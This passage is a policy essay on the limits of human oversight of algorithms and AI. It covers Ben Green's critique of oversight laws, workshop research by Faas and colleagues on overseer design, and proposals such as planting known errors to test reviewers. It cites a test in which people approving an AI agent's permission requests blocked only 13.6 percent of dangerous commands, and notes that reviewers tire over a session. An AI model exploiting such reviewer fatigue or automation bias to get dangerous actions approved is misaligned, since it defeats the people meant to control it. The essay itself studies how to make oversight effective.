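The main objection to relying on the law comes from Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule an algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies require. They often defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

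Green argues that such policies can be harmful as well as ineffective. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and the official then takes the blame for errors that the agency and the software company should have prevented. So a law can keep people employed as overseers while making it easier to use systems that nobody oversees effectively.

In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people blocked only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, which suggests that the problem extends beyond government. But Green's objection applies mainly to people who review individual decisions. METR's reviewers had weeks to examine a company's claims and found weaknesses in them. The objection therefore applies less to a law that requires institutional audits than to one that requires a person to approve each output.

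One reply to Green is that most oversight jobs are badly designed and better ones might work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) starts from four conditions that earlier researchers proposed for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can weaken, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Articles 14 and 26 deal fairly well with power and knowledge. They do much less about tiredness and motivation, although they do require that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. The people in Anthropic's test had the power to block every command, yet they blocked fewer as the session went on.

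Faas and colleagues held workshops with four groups of three experts, who first had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Each person had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted to know clearly what they were responsible for, understand how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully and have contact with other overseers.

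From this, Faas and colleagues derived twelve recommendations for designing the software that overseers use. The recommendations are sensible, but the participants' designs were paper mock-ups, so the workshops could not test whether better design helps people catch more errors. The experiment by Jain and colleagues is stronger evidence because it measured accuracy, and it found that people helped when they judged only the cases in which the AI was unsure. Margondai and colleagues also argue that employers should redesign the human role rather than defend it as it is, but they find that this shift has barely begun to appear in labour-market data.

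Regulators could also require organisations to plant known errors and report how many their overseers catch, and could set a minimum amount of practice where skills fade. Green proposes a similar requirement for governments. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency intends, and then submit its case to public review. Such a rule would improve some oversight jobs and eliminate others, because an agency whose overseers failed the test could no longer use them to justify the algorithm.
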